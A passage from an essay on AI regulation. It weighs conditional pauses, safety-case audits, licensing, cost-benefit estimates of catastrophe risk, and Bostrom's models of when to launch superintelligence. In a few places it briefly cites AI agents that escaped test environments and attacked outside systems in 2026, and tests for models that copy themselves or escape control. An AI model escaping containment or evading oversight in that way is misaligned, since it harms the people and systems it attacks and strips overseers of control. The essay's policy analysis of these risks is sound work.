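Capabilities have grown faster than OpenAI expected. In November 2025, it predicted that AI would make "very small discoveries" in 2026 and more significant ones from 2028. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers that mathematicians had failed to solve since 1859. Fast progress can still come in small steps, but if a leading developer can be wrong by more than a year about what its field will achieve, safety researchers may also be unprepared for the next model's abilities.

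The best public data on how smoothly AI develops are OpenAI's perplexity losses, released in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Lower figures mean better prediction of text. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities between 0.70 and 0.68, a further fall about as large as the one from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. He thinks a new "avalanche" of fundamental advances in training models to predict text could come as soon as 2027.

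In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), Mowshowitz points out that the scores barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and then improved greatly by GPT-6.2. Models still became much more useful during the plateau, mainly because developers improved the later stages of training and taught models to reason at length. Perplexity doesn't capture those gains. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that measurement error partly explains the shape of the curve. Mowshowitz doubts this, though OpenAI admits that it had little unseen text to test on.

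Yudkowsky's more basic objection was that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which perplexity score. Developers might watch perplexity fall smoothly without knowing that the next drop of 0.02 would bring a dangerous skill. Limits on perplexity could keep each step small, which would help Nadia, but they would help Tom only if smaller steps made the dangerous one easier to recognise.

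### Stopping when tests reveal danger

Under a conditional pause, companies keep improving their models until one crosses a threshold in a test, then stop until they can show that they have dealt with the danger. A regulator might set the threshold at an agent that can complete 80% of the steps needed to copy itself and survive on its own, with 80% reliability. This policy is a compromise between releasing models in the hope of correcting them and halting development before anyone has found a dangerous one.

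Supporters prefer this to an unconditional pause partly because it lets researchers study more capable models before the halt. They also argue that evidence of danger could persuade governments to accept a longer halt than they would agree to in advance. And people who disagree about how dangerous AI is can agree not to build a system that fails a sensible test, especially since companies wouldn't have to stop anything they already do.

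An unconditional pause is simpler and harder to evade, and it doesn't depend on a test catching the danger in time. Regulators can reduce the risk of a test missing the danger by setting the threshold low, but then developers stop earlier and lose some of the knowledge they would have gained by continuing. If a treaty takes several years to negotiate, governments that wait for an alarming result before starting talks may also have no agreement ready when it comes.

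Conditional pauses could help Tom if the dangerous jump appears in testing before use. But developers would have to be able to train and test the model safely, and its abilities would have to be visible in the tests.

OpenAI applied a rule of this kind to Astra, then an upcoming model, in August 2026. After testing, it could not rule out that Astra had "critical" cyber capabilities, which include carrying out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. The company's safety framework therefore required it to slow development until it had the right safeguards, as Axios reported in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI didn't have to wait for proof of danger before acting, but it had written the rule itself, ran the tests and could decide when its safeguards were good enough. By mid-November it was already offering a later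 version, GPT-6.2 Astra, to outside developers.

Supporters of stricter rules want independent auditors to decide whether an AI company can proceed. Under pacing based on safety cases, a company must convince the auditors that a model will not cause harm or escape human control before deploying it. If it fails, it must halt development until it has answered their concerns. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, published by the AI Futures Project, argues that this would stop development too late. He compares it to driving towards a cliff and planning to stop near the edge, when the brakes may be weaker than expected.

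Westover thinks the plan would be a mistake even if it were possible to identify every dangerous deployment. Someone could steal a nearly dangerous model, or the methods for building it, and finish the work elsewhere. A halt that began without warning would also leave little time for an international agreement, whereas a company that accepts the disadvantages of slowing down now shows other countries that it is serious. And if companies had to justify releases to auditors, they might keep their best models private, so the public would know less about what AI can do.

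His other main objection is that the science is too weak. Nobody knows how to make a compelling case that a model capable of doing great harm is safe. Auditors would have to rely on judgement while under pressure from companies, so dangerous development might continue with official approval. Westover worries less that auditors would hold models back for so long that an adversary gets ahead.

A differently written rule could meet part of the first objection. OpenAI's slowdown on Astra covered internal development as well as release, and regulators could require a safety case to include protection against theft. The weak science is harder to address, because every conditional pause needs somebody to interpret the tests. It also affects Altman and Brockman's proposal, since they haven't specified what safeguards would be enough at any threshold.

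Westover suggests stopgap rules that don't require judging each model, such as a six-month age limit on models used for AI research, or a cap on the computing power for that research at 10% of its level at the end of 2026. Regulators could check these limits more easily than a safety case, and keep them in place while researchers learn to measure the risk. But fixed limits slow safe models as much as dangerous ones, and they can backfire if a rival keeps going, as the age limit did in Gan's model of two racing countries. Westover thinks the American lead over China is large enough for the United States to slow down.

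## Does a risk of a few per cent justify strict regulation?

A P(doom) of only a few per cent could justify strict regulation. Such rules slow companies down and cost money, but a catastrophe would do so much harm that avoiding a small chance of it could be worth trillions of dollars, even to a government that cares only about its own living citizens.

### The value of removing a 1% risk

About 340 million people live in the United States. If each has a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe, the expected number of deaths is 3.4 million. American agencies often value preventing a death at about $10 million. At that value, removing the risk is worth $34 trillion, and a rule that halves it is worth $17 trillion.

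The current official value is higher, at $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012, according to the US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021). At that value, removing the risk is worth about $48 trillion and halving it about $24 trillion. By comparison, the US economy was producing about $31.1 trillion a year in the third quarter of 2025, according to FRED's *Gross Domestic Product (GDP); Sum of Pieces, Transactions* (2026).

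Economists call the $10 million or $14.2 million the value of a statistical life. They estimate it from what people pay to avoid small risks. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to lower their chance of dying this year by 1 in 10,000, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. American agencies mostly base their estimates on the extra wages that workers receive for dangerous jobs.

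This method works less well when the risk is large and everyone shares it. Valuing every American life at $10 million gives a total of $3,400 trillion, or about 110 years of GDP, which nobody could pay. Avoiding even a 1% risk of death would be valued at $100,000 a person, more than a year's GDP per head. People who would pay $1,000 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 risk might not be able to pay $100,000 to avoid a 1 in 100 risk, so the calculation may overstate what the country would give up.

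The calculation also gives no value to foreigners or people not yet born. And a worker who takes a dangerous job for higher pay expects her children and her country to outlive her, so her wage doesn't measure how much more she would pay to prevent everyone from dying with her. The $17 trillion is therefore a rough guide, which can show that a rule costing $100 billion would be a bargain if it halved the risk, but not whether one costing $15 trillion would be worthwhile.

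### Jones's estimate of how much to spend

The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, built a model in which people divide their income between consumption and reducing a single extinction risk that arrives after ten years. His baseline case assumes that:

- the risk is 1% if nobody spends anything on safety
- spending can remove at most half of that risk
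- spending one full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part
- a life is worth $10 million, and future generations count for nothing.

The best plan in this case spends 15.8% of GDP every year and lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Jones then ran the model 10 million times with randomly chosen assumptions, including a risk anywhere from 0% to 2%. On average, the best plan spent 8.1% of GDP a year. It spent at least 1% in 65% of the runs and nothing in 33%.

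| Change to the baseline case | Best spending (share of GDP per year) |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| The risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| The risk is 2% | 23.2% |
| Spending can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes only a fifth of the removable part | 7.2% |
| The risk arrives after 20 years | 10.2% |
| A future generation as large as today's population also counts | 29.5% |

How well the spending works matters about as much as the size of the risk. In most of the runs with no spending, the risk is low and the safety measures are ineffective.

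These percentages look far too high even on Jones's assumptions. He values removing all the removable risk at about 60% of one year's GDP, but spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs 158% of a year's GDP. The model seems to count the safety gained from ten years of spending but only one year of lost consumption. If it counted all ten, the baseline case would justify no spending, because the first dollar would buy only about 40 cents' worth of safety.

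A smaller programme could still be worthwhile. Jones told Gilson (2026) that the United States should spend at least 1% of GDP, or more than $310 billion a year. Over ten years that comes to about $3.1 trillion, which would pay for itself if it cut the risk from 1% to 0.91%. To do that, safety spending would have to be almost three times as effective as Jones assumes in his baseline case. Nobody has measured how effective it is, and the first few billion dollars might achieve much more than later ones.

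Jones also compares AI with Covid-19. The United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP to limit a disease that killed around 0.3% of those at risk, so he thinks a similar sacrifice for AI could be reasonable. A rich country will therefore accept large losses to avoid a risk of death below 1%. However, people could see the pandemic killing others and knew that staying apart would slow it, but they have neither kind of evidence about extinction from AI. Jones himself says there is little reason to think 4% was the right amount.

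### Spending that the present generation would want

A more modest proposal needs much weaker assumptions. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley consider a package of measures against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters that would cost the United States less than $400 billion over a decade. They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people, and assume that the package lowers the probability of one by at least 0.1 percentage points.

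They then make the calculation deliberately unfavourable to the package:

1. With fewer than 9 billion people in the world, each American would have at least a 5/9 chance of dying in such a catastrophe. For 330 million Americans, a cut of 0.1 points saves at least 181,500 lives in expectation.
2. At $7 million a life, the lowest value in the official range at the time, that is worth $1.27 trillion.
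3. If the government pays at once but the benefit comes only after ten years, discounting at 7% a year reduces this to $646 billion.
4. About 80% of the benefit, or $517 billion, goes to Americans already alive.

The package therefore passes a cost-benefit test even if future generations are given no weight. If it cuts the risk by 0.5 percentage points, which Shulman and Thornley consider a better estimate, and we use more usual figures for the value of a life and the discount rate, its benefits are over 20 times its costs.

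The figure of 0.1 percentage points is a judgement, which they defend by imagining many worlds that match what people know about this one and asking whether the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one of every thousand. Most of the money would go on pandemics, with at most $10 billion for AI safety and governance. On the same cautious figures, though, the AI spending would pay for itself if it lowered the probability of catastrophe by about 1.5 in 100,000, so even someone with a very low P(doom) could support it.

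Shulman and Thornley think there are limits to what governments should sacrifice to reduce the risk. Building sealed underground colonies, or paying researchers large salaries to stop working on a slightly dangerous technology, would in their view make sense only if losing future generations were an overwhelming moral loss. Very cautious regulation could also deprive people now alive of cures and other benefits. They argue that voters would reject such sacrifices, whereas under their own proposal, which is meant to pass an ordinary cost-benefit test, people would mostly be paying for their own safety.

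### Precaution when nobody knows the probability

All of these calculations need a probability, and the precautionary principle is a family of rules for acting without a reliable one. Under the mild version in the 1992 Rio Declaration, which Sunstein (2002) quotes with approval in *The Paralyzing Principle*, governments facing a threat of serious or irreversible damage should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. This version rules out waiting for proof, but it doesn't specify how much a government should give up to reduce the risk.

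Cass Sunstein, a law professor at Harvard, has defended stronger forms of precaution in limited circumstances, one of which is when people can't undo the harm. In *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), he argues that regulators who don't know how likely or how large such a harm is should pay for an "option" to prevent it later.

Suppose a new AI system has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe if its developer releases it. A safe release is worth 100, a catastrophe 0, and never releasing the system 90. Releasing it now has an expected value of 0.95 × 100 = 95. A year of testing would lower the value of a safe release to 99, but if the system is dangerous, testing would have a 60% chance of exposing the danger, and the developer would then withhold the system. Testing first has an expected value of 0.95 × 99 + 0.05 × 0.6 × 90 ≈ 96.8, which is higher than that of releasing the system now or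 never releasing it. If testing could not expose a dangerous system, the year's delay would lower the expected value to about 94.1.

Sunstein warns that regulation can cause irreversible harm too. A patient who dies while waiting for a cure is one example.

Under the maximin rule, a regulator chooses the option whose worst possible result is least bad. Philosophers have defended the rule for cases of Knightian uncertainty, in which people can list the possible outcomes but can't give them probabilities. John Rawls thought it most plausible when the chooser also cares little about the gains she gives up and can hardly accept the worst outcomes of the other options. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner added that the threat must be realistic.

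AI doesn't fit Rawls's conditions for the maximin rule well, because people care a lot about what they might gain from it. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, says that eliminating AI's worst cases would mean losing extraordinary gains in money, health and safety. He still concludes that strong protective measures are reasonable when a genuine catastrophe has an unknown probability and waiting to learn more would be imprudent. The maximin rule works best when the options have similar advantages, so it supports choosing a tested release over an untested one more strongly than it supports choosing no release.

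A regulator who knows only a range for the risk often doesn't need maximin. Sunstein recommends break-even analysis, which means checking whether a rule would be worth its cost even at the bottom of the range. If the risk is between 1% and 10% and a rule would halve it, the benefit to Americans is between $17 trillion and $170 trillion, valuing each life at $10 million. Any cost well below $17 trillion is therefore acceptable wherever in the range the risk lies.

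The economist Martin Weitzman gave another reason to worry about extreme disasters, which is that their probability distribution may have a fat tail, meaning that very large disasters are not much rarer than moderately large ones. Suppose, for illustration, that an AI accident killing 1,000 people has a 10% chance, and that each tenfold increase in deaths makes an accident one-fifth as likely. An accident killing a billion people then has a probability of only 0.00064%, but it contributes 64 times as many expected deaths as the one killing 1,000. If each tenfold increase instead made an accident one-hundredth as likely, the largest accidents would add almost nothing to expected deaths.

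Weitzman's *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009) showed that uncertainty about how a system works fattens the tail of the distribution of outcomes, even after people learn from the available data. In his "Dismal Theorem", the expected loss has no finite value, so ordinary cost-benefit analysis fails. The economist William Nordhaus noted that this requires strong aversion to risk as well as a fat tail. The expected loss is also finite if a government puts a finite value on each life and counts only people now alive, since the largest possible loss is then the death of everyone alive. Weitzman's argument is therefore a good reason not to judge AI by its most likely outcome, but it doesn't justify unlimited sacrifices for safety.

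### Risk limits in other industries

Regulators of nuclear power and aviation accept far less than a 1% risk. The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, aims for no more than a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of damage to a reactor's core. *Nuclear Reactor Risk Assessment*, from What is Nuclear, puts the goal for a large early release of radioactive material at 1 in 100,000 per year. The NRC treats these as goals rather than legal limits. American aviation rules set the one-in-a-billion limit per flight-hour that the AI Futures Project compared with its risk cap.

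A 1% risk of AI catastrophe over ten years is about 1 in 1,000 a year, which is a hundred times the goal of 1 in 100,000 a year for a large radioactive release from one reactor. But a country with 100 reactors that each just met that goal would also have about a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of a large release somewhere. The main difference is that the AI catastrophe could kill everyone, while a release could devastate a region.

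Consent differs too, because firefighters choose their job and are paid for it, while a 1% risk over ten years would fall on everybody, whether or not they agreed to it. What is Nuclear lists a yearly death rate for firefighters of about 40 in 100,000, less than half the rate that such a risk would impose.

These comparisons support strict rules without any estimate of AI's benefits, since a regulator wouldn't let a reactor exceed its safety goal a hundredfold just because electricity is useful. They help less in deciding what the rules should require. Nuclear engineers can estimate the chance of an accident from the failure rates of pumps, valves and other parts. No AI company can make such an estimate for loss of control, so a government that demanded similar proof before every release would in practice impose a halt.

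### People with low estimates who support strict rules

Jones, whom Gilson describes as no "doomer", argues that even a 1% probability of catastrophe would justify economically large action. The 1% is a benchmark for his argument and may not be his own estimate. He suggests taxing the chips used for AI to pay for safety research, and sketches international controls like those on nuclear weapons.

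Gary Marcus supports strict rules for reasons other than extinction risk. In an interview in the Taipei Times (2023), he said he was "not personally that concerned about extinction risk, at least for now". A few weeks earlier he had urged the US Senate to back a national or international agency for AI, according to TRENDS MENA's *Human extinction threat ‘overblown’ says AI sage Marcus*. He worried more about companies building systems they couldn't control well. In Calcalist's *This is the teenage phase of AI*, he also said that convincing disinformation could make it hard for democracies to function.

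Marcus's case for regulation, unlike Jones's, would therefore hold even if the risk of extinction were zero. Marcus and Jones might also want different rules. An agency that worked only on Marcus's concerns could focus on fake videos and unreliable products and never check whether a model can escape its developer's control.

### Do the objections defeat the calculation?

Critics of precaution, including Sunstein in several works, say that it applies equally to the risk of losing benefits. In *Maximin*, Sunstein (2020) calls possible "miracles" a mirror image of worst cases, and considers maximin a terrible rule for regulation in general. By this reasoning, a government that fears a small chance of extinction from AI should also consider a small chance that AI cures most diseases.

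The same value of a statistical life can measure this loss. What is Nuclear's table puts the yearly death rate of the American public at 870 in 100,000, or about 3 million deaths in a population of 340 million. Suppose, for illustration, that advanced AI would prevent a tenth of them. A rule that delays it by a year then costs about 300,000 lives, worth $3 trillion. That is much less than the $17 trillion gained by halving a 1% risk. If AI would prevent half of all deaths, the year's delay costs about $15 trillion, and a two-year delay does more harm than good. The objection can therefore defeat the case for a long delay, but a three-month wait for tests would cost about $3.7 trillion even if AI would prevent half of all deaths. (Jones's own 2024 paper on growth and AI risk found that fairly large risks can be worth taking if AI makes people live longer.)

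Another complaint is that anyone can invent a small probability of disaster for anything. But if someone claims that a new toaster has a one-in-a-billion chance of killing every American, removing that risk is worth only $3.4 million. Made-up probabilities this small can't justify expensive rules if the calculation counts only people now alive, but they become a serious problem if it also counts trillions of possible future people.

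A bigger problem is that people can make up larger probabilities. Sunstein imagines a society that faces as many as a thousand possible catastrophes, none with a known probability. Spending heavily to eliminate each one could ruin the society and leave nothing for dangers it knows to be likely. Regulators therefore need some reason to take a threat seriously. They have more reason with AI than with most imagined disasters, because many of the people who build it say it could kill everyone, and companies' agents have already escaped from test environments and attacked outside systems. That evidence doesn't establish a risk of 1%. If the true figure were 0.01%, halving it would be worth $170 billion, which could still pay for a lot of testing but not for a long halt.

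Regulation might also fail to reduce the risk, and the $17 trillion figure assumes a rule that halves it. Supporters therefore need to explain how their rule would work, but this objection doesn't show that a 1% risk is too small to act on. To be worthwhile, a rule that costs $310 billion over ten years needs to remove only about 0.009 percentage points, less than a hundredth of a 1% risk.

Harmful side effects of regulation matter more to people with low estimates of the risk. Suppose a licensing system would halve the risk of an AI catastrophe, but would concentrate so much power in a few companies and officials that it adds 0.6 points to the chance of a permanent dictatorship. Assume for simplicity that the dictatorship would be as bad as the catastrophe. Someone who puts the AI risk at 20% should accept the system, because it cuts that risk by 10 points. Someone who puts it at 1% should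 reject the system, because it cuts the risk by only 0.5 points, less than the 0.6 it adds. Since no rule can remove more than the whole baseline risk, a person with a low estimate needs to be surer that the rule has no serious side effects. A rule can also backfire when a rival is racing, as in Gan's model, where two domestic safety rules raised the risk for the whole world.

### Why licensing is easier to justify than a halt

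The more a policy costs, the more good it has to do to be justified. The table values each life at $10 million and counts only Americans. The costs are illustrative ten-year totals, without discounting.

| Policy and its cost | Smallest cut in risk that pays for it |
|---|---|
| Testing by independent experts: $10 billion | 0.0003 points |
| Licensing that costs 0.1% of GDP a year: $310 billion | 0.009 points |
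| Very strict licensing that costs 1% of GDP a year: $3.1 trillion | 0.09 points |
| A halt that gives up benefits worth 10% of GDP a year: $31 trillion | 0.9 points |

To be justified, the halt would have to remove more than nine-tenths of the risk at a baseline of 1%, while removing less than a fifth would be enough at 5%. The first two policies could be justified at either baseline even if they reduced the risk only very slightly. A short halt would cost much less than a ten-year one, so someone with a low estimate of the risk could support it if she had good reason to think researchers would use the time well.

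Licensing and testing also let people learn more before they decide how much to give up. A government that requires companies to get permission before training or releasing the most capable models can approve safe ones, refuse dangerous ones and tighten its standards as evidence arrives. Sunstein recommends giving something up to keep this kind of option open. Licensing also gives the government some of what it would need to enforce a halt, including inspectors, records of large training runs and the legal power to refuse permission.

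Liability makes developers pay for the harm they cause, so it costs little when a model does little damage. A company that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to prevent them, and regulators don't have to predict every fault. But the threat of a lawsuit is a weak deterrent against an accident that would leave nobody to sue. Charging companies in advance for the risk would also be hard. At $10 million a life, even a 0.01% chance of killing every American is an expected loss of $340 billion, more than almost any company could pay. Liability can therefore encourage companies to prevent smaller failures, but testing and licensing have to deal with the largest ones.

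A licensing system can be lenient or strict, depending on the evidence companies must provide. If they need only describe their safety procedures, the licence may barely lower the risk. If they must prove that a model is as safe as a nuclear reactor, every frontier model might fail, and the policy would then have the same drawbacks as a halt. Someone who puts the risk at 1% has good reason to want a standard between these, such as independent tests for particular dangerous abilities and the power to block models that fail.

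## How much risk do different values accept?

In the case for licensing, the only lives counted were those of Americans now alive, valued at $10 million each. People who accept all the probabilities in that case can still disagree about policy, because some care greatly about future generations and others about the centuries of life that superintelligence might give people alive today.

### A gamble for a longer life

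The person-affecting view counts only effects on particular people, here those now alive, and gives no weight to the loss of people who would have been born later. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) works out what this view implies for AI. About 170,000 people die every day, so he compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal disease and rejects the popular comparison with Russian roulette.

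His simplest model has two options, launching superintelligence immediately or never launching it. Without superintelligence, people now alive have about 40 years left on average. If the launch succeeds, they have about 1,400, and if it fails, everyone dies at once. If the probability of failure is x, launching raises life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, which holds when x is below about 97%.

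Bostrom gets the 40 years by subtracting the world's median age, a little over 30, from a life expectancy at birth of about 73, and rounding. The 1,400 years come from the death rate of healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries, about 0.07% a year. If that rate stayed constant for life, a person would live 1/0.0007 ≈ 1,400 years on average. Neither number needs to be exact, since the limit would still be 95% if the right figures were 50 and 1,000 years.

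The result depends much more on the assumption that success brings everyone a cure for ageing. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%. If it had a 10% chance of giving them 1,400 years and otherwise added nothing, the limit would be 77%.

It also matters how people value a very long life. Bostrom's formulas give these limits as he adds one consideration after another:

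- **Discounting.** If each year counts 3% less than the year before, the limit falls from 97% to 44%, because years that are centuries away count for almost nothing.
- **Quality of life.** If life after superintelligence is also twice as good as life now, the limit rises to 72%.
- **Diminishing value.** If extra years are also worth less to people who already have many, the limit falls to 61%. Such people would refuse a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying at once.

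### When to launch

In Bostrom's next model, each year of delay lets safety research lower the risk from superintelligence by a fixed percentage, but about 2.5% of people die of ordinary causes that year. Waiting is worthwhile until the risk has fallen to (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r), where m₀ is the yearly death rate before launch (0.025), m₁ is the yearly death rate afterwards (0.0007), and r is the rate at which the risk falls.

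If research removes 10% of the risk each year, r is about 0.105 and people should launch when the risk reaches 19%. Reaching that level takes about eight months from a starting risk of 20%, and 9.4 years from 50%. The table gives Bostrom's optimal delays at this rate of progress. Each row adds to the assumptions in the row above.

| What people value | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
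| Years of life | none | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| Discounted at 3% a year | none | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| Life afterwards is twice as good | none | none | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| Extra years lose value | none | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

Delays should be longest when safety progress is fairly slow. With a starting risk of 50% and no discounting, people should launch immediately if research removes 1% of the risk a year, because waiting achieves too little. They should wait 9.4 years if it removes 10% a year, but only 3.9 years if it removes half, because the work is soon done.

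A better life after launch shortens the best delay only up to a point, because a more valuable outcome is also a reason to improve the odds of reaching it. With 3% discounting and 10% progress, nobody should launch at a risk above 34%, however good success would be.

### Fast development and a late pause

Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest when researchers have the finished system but have not yet released it for general use. They can then test the system itself and use its abilities in their research. In one of his scenarios, developers would normally reach this stage in ten years, during which research removes 5% of the risk a year. Once they have the system, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for about four months and 25% a year for the following year, before progress slows again.

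If the starting risk is 20%, the best plan in this scenario is to reach the capability immediately, if that is possible, and then pause for 1.3 years. Superintelligence arrives nine years sooner than if developers kept to the normal schedule and then paused for the best length of time, but the risk at launch is about 10.5% instead of 8.3%. On the person-affecting view, the extra two percentage points are worth accepting because about a fifth of the people now alive would die during those nine years.

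Bostrom summarizes this strategy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The strategy depends on his assumption that AI can cause a catastrophe only at launch, so hurrying to develop the capability is safe in itself. However, several of the escapes of 2026 happened before release. In Gan's model, where danger builds up throughout takeoff, pausing immediately was usually better than pausing late.

The length of the pause also needs to depend on evidence. Bostrom adds imperfect safety tests to a scenario in which the capability is five years away. Developers then launch early if the system keeps passing and wait longer if it keeps failing. With the tests, the average pause rises from 1.3 to 3.2 years and the average risk at launch falls from 20.2% to 17.3%.

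The paper leaves out future generations, the moral status of digital minds and the possibility that people are living in a simulation. It also assumes that a single decision-maker can set the launch date. Bostrom lists many ways a real pause could go wrong, such as a national security exemption that could move development into the military. He therefore says that the analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

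### How much risk is extra wealth worth?

Most of the benefit in Bostrom's model comes from longer life. *The AI Dilemma* (Jones 2024) begins with wealth instead. In its simplest model, AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year but carries a 1% risk of human extinction each year. Society chooses how long to use AI before switching it off for good, which ends both the growth and the risk.

How much risk is acceptable depends on γ (gamma), which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people become richer. If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to wellbeing. If γ is 2 or more, wellbeing approaches an upper limit as consumption grows.

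| γ | Years of using AI | Consumption multiplied by | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.6 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.3 | 2% |

Jones assumes that a year of life is initially worth six times a year's consumption. As people get richer, they have more to lose by dying and less to gain from further growth. They should stop when a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, because 10% more consumption then just makes up for a 1% risk of losing everything. They reach that point after four decades if γ is 1, but in under five years if γ is 2.

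Jones found that longer life can justify much larger risks than greater wealth can, because extra years of life lose value more slowly than extra wealth. Suppose a person has a 1% chance of dying each year and discounts the future at 1% a year. AI would raise her consumption growth from 2% to 10% a year but carry a one-time risk of extinction at the start. With γ at 2, she should accept a risk of up to 5%. Infinite wealth would raise that limit only to 7%, but if AI brought 10% growth and also halved her yearly chance of dying, the limit would be 29%. With γ at 1, the faster growth alone would justify a risk of up to 36%.

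Someone who doubts that AI will greatly extend life should therefore accept far less risk than Bostrom's figures suggest, unless she thinks people keep benefiting from more wealth however rich they get. She may also prefer to wait. In *‘The AI Dilemma’*, Houlden (2024) added the option of a pause to Jones's analysis and, after correcting an error in the code, found that pausing first is best in some cases.

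### Counting future generations

Future generations lose very little from a delay as long as they still come into existence, but they lose everything if humanity goes extinct. Suppose humanity would flourish for a billion years after a successful launch. A ten-year delay would lose a hundred-millionth of that future, so it would be worthwhile if it cut the risk of extinction by more than a millionth of a percentage point.

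But something else could destroy humanity while it waits. In 2021 Damon Binder built a model of this trade-off, cited by Bostrom, in which the only goal is to maximise the chance that humanity survives to achieve its potential. If λ is the yearly risk of extinction from other causes and r is the rate at which safety research reduces the risk from superintelligence, humanity should launch superintelligence when its risk has fallen to λ/(λ + r). If safety research removes 10% of the AI risk each year, that threshold is about 1% when λ is 0.1% and about 4.5% when λ is 0.5%. A risk of a few per cent can therefore be acceptable even to someone who cares only about humanity's long-run survival.

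This formula is almost the same as Bostrom's, but it uses the yearly risk of extinction instead of an individual's yearly risk of death. An individual's risk of death is about 25 times the risk of extinction, so launching is acceptable at up to a 19% risk of catastrophe on the person-affecting view, and up to about 1% in Binder's model. A government that fears destruction in a nuclear war would also use a higher λ than humanity as a whole should. If it put its own yearly risk of destruction at 1%, it would launch at up to about a 9% risk of catastrophe.

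Adding up all future people can also produce strange conclusions. *It's Good To Create Happy People*, an essay arguing that their existence matters, says there could be 10⁵² of them or more. Lowering the risk of extinction by one part in 10⁴⁰ would then be worth a trillion lives, over a hundred times the number of people now alive. In the discussion under *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one reader called it a "ghastly moral stance" to treat everyone now alive as a rounding error. Such conclusions are a good reason not to let the number of possible people settle every question, but they don't show that extinction would be bad only for the people who died.

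If future life is discounted at 3% a year, a constant population's entire future is worth only about as much as 33 years of its present life, so surviving for a million years is hardly better than surviving for a few centuries. Suppose superintelligence would cut the other risks of extinction from 0.1% to 0.001% a year but make life no better. The highest risk of AI catastrophe worth accepting to get it would then be 3%, and people who could wait should wait until the risk fell below 1%.

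If life afterwards would be twice as good, those limits rise to 52% and 12%, because discounting also makes people impatient for the better life to begin. Many people think it is wrong to discount wellbeing just because it comes later. At a discount rate of 3% a year, one death today counts as much as about 20 deaths a century from now.

### Objections to Bostrom's calculation

In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström objects that Bostrom considers only people now alive and leaves future generations for another paper. He thinks this lets Bostrom make a case for speed and then disown it if anyone complains. In the discussion under his paper, Bostrom said that he would not endorse the person-affecting view overall, and that it could be one part of a more complex view. Philosophers often study a theory without fully endorsing it. But Bostrom's conclusion calls surgery the appropriate comparison without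 adding that this holds only on the person-affecting view, so readers could easily take it as general advice.

Häggström's second objection is that most people care about things the calculation leaves out, such as humanity continuing after their own death. He guesses that the average person would not accept even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse in exchange for living to 1,000, though he cites no survey.

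A reader of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* tested how much a modest wish of this kind would change the result. With a starting risk of 20% and 10% safety progress, the best delay in Bostrom's model is eight months, which gives people a life expectancy of about 1,120 years. If they would give up a tenth of those years for future generations, the best delay rises to 11 years. The risk at launch would fall from about 19% to 6%, but roughly a quarter of the people now alive would die of ordinary causes before then. So the case for haste is weak for anyone who cares even moderately about humanity's future.

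#### Sacrificing most people for a few

Bostrom notes that the risk in his model can also stand for the expected share of people who die at launch. The same reader pointed out that the simplest model would then approve of killing 97% of people at random if the other 3% could live for 1,400 years, since 0.03 × 1,400 = 42 is more than 40. Most people would find that monstrous. Yet for someone who cares at all about future generations, a 97% chance of killing everyone is even worse, because the random killing would leave survivors who could rebuild.

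Bostrom replied that his model shows when launching raises life expectancy, and that it would be misleading to call a 97% risk "acceptable". He added that deliberately killing people may be wrong in a way that allowing technology to advance is not, and that the lottery would leave people with very unequal lives. These differences are real, but developers who launched at a 97% risk would know they were very likely to kill everyone, so hoping for a better result would be a poor defence. The example shows that a higher average life expectancy isn't enough to justify a launch.

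#### Consent

Häggström thinks developers should have the informed consent of at least a solid majority of the world's population before they build superintelligence, and is shocked that Bostrom doesn't discuss consent at all. Nobody could opt out of a launch the way a patient can refuse surgery. Bostrom answered in the discussion that people can study which choices would serve various interests without settling who should decide. That is true, but it means no company or government gets the right to act on the calculation just by doing it.

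People's interests also conflict. If the only choice is superintelligence now or never, and future years are discounted at 3%, a person with ten years left gains from a launch at any risk below 76%, while a person with 60 years left gains only if the risk is below 34%. A launch at a 50% risk would therefore be in the first person's interest but not the second's. Bostrom recognises this conflict and argues that giving extra weight to people who are badly off, including the old and the sick, would favour an earlier launch.

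A delay also affects people who never agreed to it, since some will die before a cure arrives. Whether this is as serious as launching without consent depends on whether failing to save people is as bad as killing them. Someone who thinks killing is much worse can reject a gamble that would raise everyone's life expectancy.

#### Medical progress without superintelligence

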